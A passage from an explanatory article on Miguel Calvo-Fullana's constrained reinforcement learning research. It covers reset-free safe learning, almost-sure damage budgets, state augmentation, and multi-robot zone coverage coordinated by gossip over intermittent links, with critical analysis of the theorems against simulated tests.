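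The result supports the feasibility claim, but the test was fairly easy. The requirements added up to only half of the agent's time, and the average shares were well above them. The main reward was set to zero, so the experiment does not test how close to optimal the method comes in practice. It also did not compare the method with fixed weights. The journal version appeared in July 2024, according to the bibliography page *Miguel Calvo-Fullana*.

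### Learning without resets

Training usually consists of many trial runs from the same starting state. This is easy in a simulation, but a robot at work cannot be reset after each update. In *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021) studied whether a primal-dual method still works if the agent continues from wherever it is.

After an update, the agent is in some state sₖ and learns from its next experiences how to improve the policy from there. The original problem is to improve the policy from the starting state s₀. Each state has its own gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises the Lagrangian fastest. If the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees, a small step along the gradient for sₖ also improves the policy from s₀. The authors proved that the angle is below 90 degrees if the policy's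 occupation measures from the two states are similar enough. As the policy approaches the optimum, the gradient for s₀ shrinks and the measures have to be more alike.

They are alike if the system mixes quickly, meaning the starting state's influence soon fades. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the agent's distribution over states is close to its long-run form, whatever the starting state and policy. If the mixing time is 50 steps, a discount factor of about 0.99 keeps the difference between the occupation measures below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Slower mixing requires a discount factor closer to 1.

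Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conceded that their conditions are not fully satisfactory as numerical tests. Mixing times are hard to estimate, and an alternative condition depends on the probability of the least visited state, which may be close to zero because a safe agent avoids some states. The mixing assumption also excludes cases where a robot can break beyond repair, because the effects of that damage never fade. Learning without resets is most dangerous in those cases.

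In the navigation test, an agent had to cross a square with circular obstacles it knew nothing about in advance. The required safety level was 0.99. The multiplier started high, at 20, to make the agent cautious from the beginning. The agent reached the goal after about 750 steps. Some steps were unsafe, but the share of safe steps stayed above 0.99 throughout.

That share is a weaker measure than the Pennsylvania definition of a safe policy, which covers the whole run. A share of 0.99 allows up to seven unsafe steps out of 750. One run with several unsafe steps can't show that the agent met the stricter definition. The mixing condition probably did not hold either. The discount factor was 0.95, so rewards more than a few dozen steps ahead hardly counted, while the agent needed hundreds of steps to cross the square. The test shows that the method can work, but the theorem doesn't explain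 its success here.

The authors distinguished between learning a safe policy, which allows the agent to hit obstacles during training, and learning safely, which requires it to avoid them then too. Their theory removes the need for resets, a step that is necessary for learning safely in the real world but not sufficient. They left guarantees for safe exploration to future work. The high initial multiplier helped in the test, but it is a heuristic. It makes the agent retreat strongly from an obstacle, but an agent with no map still has to hit the obstacle to learn that it is there.

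### Long-run averages and hard limits

A long-run average is a natural requirement for a patrol, where the agent can make up for missed time, but an agent cannot make up for a collision. The feasibility theorem guarantees "with probability one" only that the average over an endless run meets the requirements, so the run may still contain any number of violations.

Other researchers apply the probability to the whole history of damage. In *Assured RL* (2020), Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada gave the agent a damage signal in addition to its reward, and an algorithm that uses the signal to identify unsafe actions in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), Castellano, Min and colleagues then set a damage budget that the agent must not exceed in any run, with probability one. They objected that primal-dual methods typically guarantee feasibility only in the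 limit and may allow an unlimited number of violations during training. They cited a 2019 conference paper by Paternain, Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Ribeiro among their examples of such methods.

Their example shows how the two kinds of limit differ. An agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. If the damage in a run can never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If the limit of 5 applies only to the expected damage, the agent can instead go left with probability 5/6 at every step. The average reward and damage are the same, but the chance of more than 5 units of damage is (5/6)⁶, or about one in three.

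An agent that sees only its position cannot tell how much of its budget it has used, so Castellano and colleagues added the remaining budget to the state. This is also state augmentation, since the policy again receives a record of how the agent stands with respect to the constraint. Unlike a multiplier, which can fall again once the agent catches up, a spent budget never recovers. It also rules some actions out entirely, whereas a multiplier only changes which actions are most attractive.

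To find out which, the method computes the smallest budget that each action requires, assuming the worst possible outcomes and the best later choices. The computation depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are, so the method can learn the budgets from relatively few samples.

The guarantee covers only a finite number of states and assumes that the learner can sample every action in every state, including dangerous ones. In practice that requires a simulator, so this method does not solve the problem of learning safely in the real world either. It also counts a damaging outcome in full, however unlikely, so in a noisy environment there may be no policy that meets the limit.

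Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) returned to long-run averages in September 2026 with *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*. Their bounds apply while the agent is still learning, whereas Calvo-Fullana's theorem describes what a trained policy achieves in the limit. Their algorithm starts without knowing the transition probabilities and never resets. After T steps, with high probability, both the total constraint violation and the reward lost relative to the best feasible policy are at most of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bounds for a computationally efficient algorithm in this general setting were of order T^(2/3). For a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, though the actual bounds also include constants.

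Yu and colleagues also add the accumulated violation to the state, an idea they credit to 2022 work on safety budgets by Sootla and colleagues. They avoid multipliers because changing a multiplier changes the reward the algorithm is planning for. Instead, they assign a fixed penalty to each level of accumulated violation and subtract the increase in that penalty from the reward at each step. These increases add up to the penalty for the final accumulated violation. The penalty grows quadratically at first and then linearly, which keeps any single increase from becoming too large.

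Their proof requires finitely many states and actions and an environment without permanent traps, and the algorithm requires the size of the feasibility margin as an input. Surpluses still offset violations in the total, so the bound suits a limit on average delay or power consumption better than a ban on collisions.

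## Universitat Pompeu Fabra: teams of robots under shared constraints

Calvo-Fullana came to Pompeu Fabra University (UPF) as a Ramón y Cajal Fellow, according to his biography in the 2025 paper by Agorio and colleagues. Ramón y Cajal is a Spanish state programme that funds researchers for several years to establish their own line of work. UPF lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in wireless communications, in a group whose full professor is Angel Lozano. In March 2026 the Department of Engineering advertised a tenure-track post close to his interests (Pompeu Fabra University, *Tenure Track position on Autonomous Wireless Systems (Sistemes Autònoms Sense Fils)*, 2026). He was the only candidate scheduled for the seminar and interview on 1 July (Pompeu Fabra University, *Calendari d'actuació de la segona fase*, 2026).

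Calvo-Fullana had already combined robots and wireless networks in his work on mobile infrastructure, where robots provide a network for others to use. He and his coauthors presented it at a robotics conference in 2020 and published the journal version, *A Networked Multi-Agent System for Mobile Wireless Infrastructure on Demand*, in 2024, according to the bibliography page *Miguel Calvo-Fullana*. In his main new work on constrained learning since then, the robots instead have another job to do and must coordinate over whatever links their positions allow.

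### More zones than robots

*Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024) takes the method from MIT, in which the policy receives the current multipliers as an input, and extends it from one agent to a team. Leopoldo Agorio is a doctoral student in Montevideo, and the last author, Juan Andrés Bazerque, was then at the University of Pittsburgh. Agorio and Bazerque probably led the work, with Calvo-Fullana and Paternain contributing the method they had developed earlier. Calvo-Fullana's fellowship grant helped fund the project.

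In the problem they studied, N robots have to watch M zones, and there are more zones than robots. Zone i earns a reward of 1 at each step if at least one robot is inside it, and 0 otherwise. A threshold cᵢ of 0.3 means that, in the long run, some robot must be in the zone at least 30% of the time. The main reward is set to zero, so the only aim is to find a feasible policy.

A second robot in the same zone adds nothing, so the problem is harder than giving each robot its own target and adding up the results. If two robots follow the same single-robot policy and both head for the zone with the highest multiplier, they accomplish no more than one robot would.

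A central controller could prevent this, but it would need to choose an action for every combination of positions. In the team's larger test, each robot's policy distinguishes 12 areas of a building, so five robots have 12⁵, or 248,832, combinations. Agorio and colleagues therefore let each robot choose its action using only its own position and the multipliers.

The robots still train together because the reward depends on all of them, and they use the same randomly drawn multipliers throughout each training episode. Each robot can provably compute its own part of the gradient from its own position and action, by averaging over what the others do. For the five-robot test, the authors first trained one robot alone and copied its policy to the other four. They then retrained the robots one at a time, keeping the other policies fixed, so each robot could adapt to its teammates' behavior.

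The 2024 paper shows the effect with two robots and four zones. With multipliers of 5, 2.5, 0 and 5, the first and last zones are equally valuable, and the trained policies send one robot to each.

### Coordination with single bits

Once the robots are at work, each one observes only whether it is in a zone itself. To update its multipliers correctly, it also needs to know which zones the others have covered. The robots share this information by gossip, with each one passing it to any neighbours in contact, which pass it on in turn.

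Each robot stores one bit for every zone and every step of the current epoch. The bit is 1 if the robot has learned that some robot was in the zone at that step. Each robot begins with its own observations and changes a 0 to a 1 whenever a neighbour has a 1 for the same zone and step. The robots never exchange their positions. With six zones and epochs of 100 steps, the full record takes 600 bits.

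A bit can be wrong only by remaining 0 because the information has not arrived. A zone then seems more neglected than it is, so a robot's copy of a multiplier can be too high but not too low. This would only cause some unnecessary visits if the robot worked alone, but in a team it can draw a robot away from its own zone to one that another robot is already covering.

The theory in the 2024 paper applies to networks that are always connected. If the two most distant robots are d links apart, information from each robot reaches all the others within d steps, and the robots can correct the multipliers for the previous epoch. Two copies of a multiplier then differ by at most ηd/T₀, where η is the step size and T₀ the length of an epoch. Under further conditions on training and step size, the team meets every requirement in the long run with probability one.

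The 2025 paper removes the assumption of a connected network. Each possible link works at each step with probability p, independently of the others, and the whole network may never be connected at any one moment. Information that has to cross d links now takes d/p steps on average, and no fixed waiting time is always long enough, so some reports arrive after the epoch ends. Under the ordinary update rule, the resulting errors could add up without limit unless the robots kept ever longer records to correct them later.

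Agorio and colleagues solved this by shrinking the old multiplier a little at every update:

λᵢ ← max(0, (1 − α) λᵢ + η (cᵢ − r̂ᵢ))

Here r̂ᵢ is the share of the epoch during which, according to the robot's record, somebody was in zone i, and α is a small number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.01, an error keeps about 37% of its size after 100 epochs and about 2% after 400. The expected difference between a robot's copy and the correct multiplier never exceeds

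ηd / (αT₀p).

Suppose d is 2 and p is one half. With the values from the five-robot test (η = 0.5, T₀ = 100 and α = 0.01), the bound is 2. By comparison, the multiplier of a zone with a threshold of 0.6 would rise towards 30 if no robot ever visited it.

This setting is harder than the one in Calvo-Fullana's doctoral work on shared channels. There, the sensors could also use outdated copies of each other's multipliers, but the delay had a fixed limit.

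### What the shrinking costs

The update does not distinguish an error from a real backlog, so it shrinks both. A robot's record of a zone's backlog therefore gradually shrinks even while the zone is still behind schedule, and some of the missing time may never be made up.

The update rule limits the size of this loss. Each epoch, a shortfall adds η times its size to the zone's multiplier, and the shrinking removes α times the multiplier's current value. If the multiplier stays bounded, the shortfall cannot add more on average over a long run than the shrinking removes, so the long-run shortfall in the zone is at most α/η times the average multiplier.

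The authors then proved that the average multiplier is at most η√(M/α). Multiplying the two gives their main theorem: with probability one, the long-run share of time in each zone is at least

cᵢ − √(αM).

The proof relies on an ideal team that, for a fixed set of multipliers, stations one robot in each of the N zones with the highest multipliers. This requires that robots can stay in a zone once they reach it. If the thresholds add up to no more than N − 1, the surplus in the covered zones, weighted by the multipliers, outweighs the deficit in the others. Real robots do worse than the ideal team because their training is imperfect, they spend part of a finite epoch traveling, and their copies of the multipliers differ. The theorem limits how much worse they may do.

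A designer can make the possible shortfall, √(αM), as small as desired by reducing α, but cutting it to a tenth requires an α one hundred times smaller. Since the theorem also sets a minimum for α proportional to η/T₀, the designer may then need much longer epochs or much smaller steps, which would make the robots react more slowly to a neglected zone.

Another option is to raise every threshold by √(αM) in the update rule, so that the team meets the original requirements even after the loss. This provably works when the higher thresholds can still be met with enough margin.

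### Five robots in an office building

The test in the 2025 paper used a 30-by-14-metre floor plan of a corridor at the University of Pittsburgh with three offices and three laboratories. Five simulated robots had to watch six circular zones of one-metre radius for at least 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. The learned policy chose each robot's target zone, and a separate navigation program steered it there. Two robots could communicate if they had a clear line of sight, or if they were within 5 metres of each other with a wall between them.

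Agorio and colleagues ran the trained team five times for 40,000 steps each, and it met all six requirements every time. Each robot spent much of its time in a different one of the five more demanding zones, and the team covered the 10% zone in the remaining time. The robot that watched the 20% zone in the next room made most of the visits to the 10% zone.

A robot was seldom in contact with more than one other, and in a sample of 1,000 steps the whole team was in contact only about twice. A robot alone in a zone receives no reports, so its multipliers for all the other zones rise until it leaves. None of the five robots stayed in one place for a whole run. In one case, a robot entered a room, came within sight of another robot already watching the zone there, and turned away towards a different zone.

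The requirements were not very demanding for a team of this size. They add up to an average of 2.1 zones covered at a time, while five robots can cover up to five. A person could solve the task by leaving four robots in the four most demanding zones and having the fifth alternate between the other two, which together need only 30% of its time. Agorio and colleagues did not test such a fixed assignment. The robots found a workable division by themselves and maintained it with very little communication, but the test does not show how they would manage if the requirements took up nearly all of their time.

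The 2024 experiment was tighter in this respect. Two robots had to watch each of four zones 30% of the time, which would take the full time of 1.2 robots, not counting travel. They met the requirements over 200,000 steps, although they were within range of each other only about 30% of the time.

### How far the theorem explains the result

With α = 0.01 and six zones, √(αM) is about 0.245, so the theorem guarantees only that the team will watch the most demanding zone 35.5% of the time, instead of the required 60%. For the two least demanding zones, with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, it guarantees nothing. The robots did far better in every run.

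The likely reason is that the proof's bound on the multipliers is very loose. When a zone falls behind, the robots go there and its multiplier comes down again. The proof uses only the fact that the robots' behaviour does not push the multipliers up on average, and does not account for how quickly it brings them down, so it allows an average multiplier of up to about 12. With the test's settings, the shortfall is at most 0.02 times the average multiplier, so an average of 1 would limit it to 0.02.

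It is also doubtful that the test satisfies the theorem's conditions. The minimum value for α is

ηdML / (pT₀δ).

In this formula, L measures how strongly the team's coverage responds to differences between the robots' multipliers, and δ is the margin that remains after training errors, which is at most 0.4 here. Even if every pair of robots were always in contact, so that d and p were both 1, an α of 0.01 would be large enough only if L were below about 0.13. The paper gives no value for L, but the ideal policy has a high L because it switches abruptly from one zone to another when the zones' multipliers change order. If L were 1, α would have to be at least 0.075, and the permitted shortfall would be 0.67, which is more than any of the six requirements.

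The authors also deliberately used a different network in the test from the one in the theorem. In the theorem, every link has a new chance of working at each step. Whether two robots in the test can communicate depends on where they are, so a broken link may stay broken while both remain in their rooms.

The theory does predict the right trend. The experiment varied the range at which robots could communicate through walls from 1 to 6 metres, with five runs at each setting. At short ranges, at least one zone fell below its requirement, and the team met all the requirements only once the range exceeded about 4 metres. A longer range makes contact more likely, which corresponds to a higher p and a smaller minimum for α. The experiment is more informative for a designer than the theorem because it shows the range below which coordination fails in this building.

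All of these tests took place in simulation. In the most realistic one, from the 2024 paper, Agorio and colleagues ran the two-robot policy on simulated TurtleBots, a common type of small research robot, as a step towards trials with real vehicles. A conventional navigation system handled collision avoidance, and the learned policy only decided where the robots should go.
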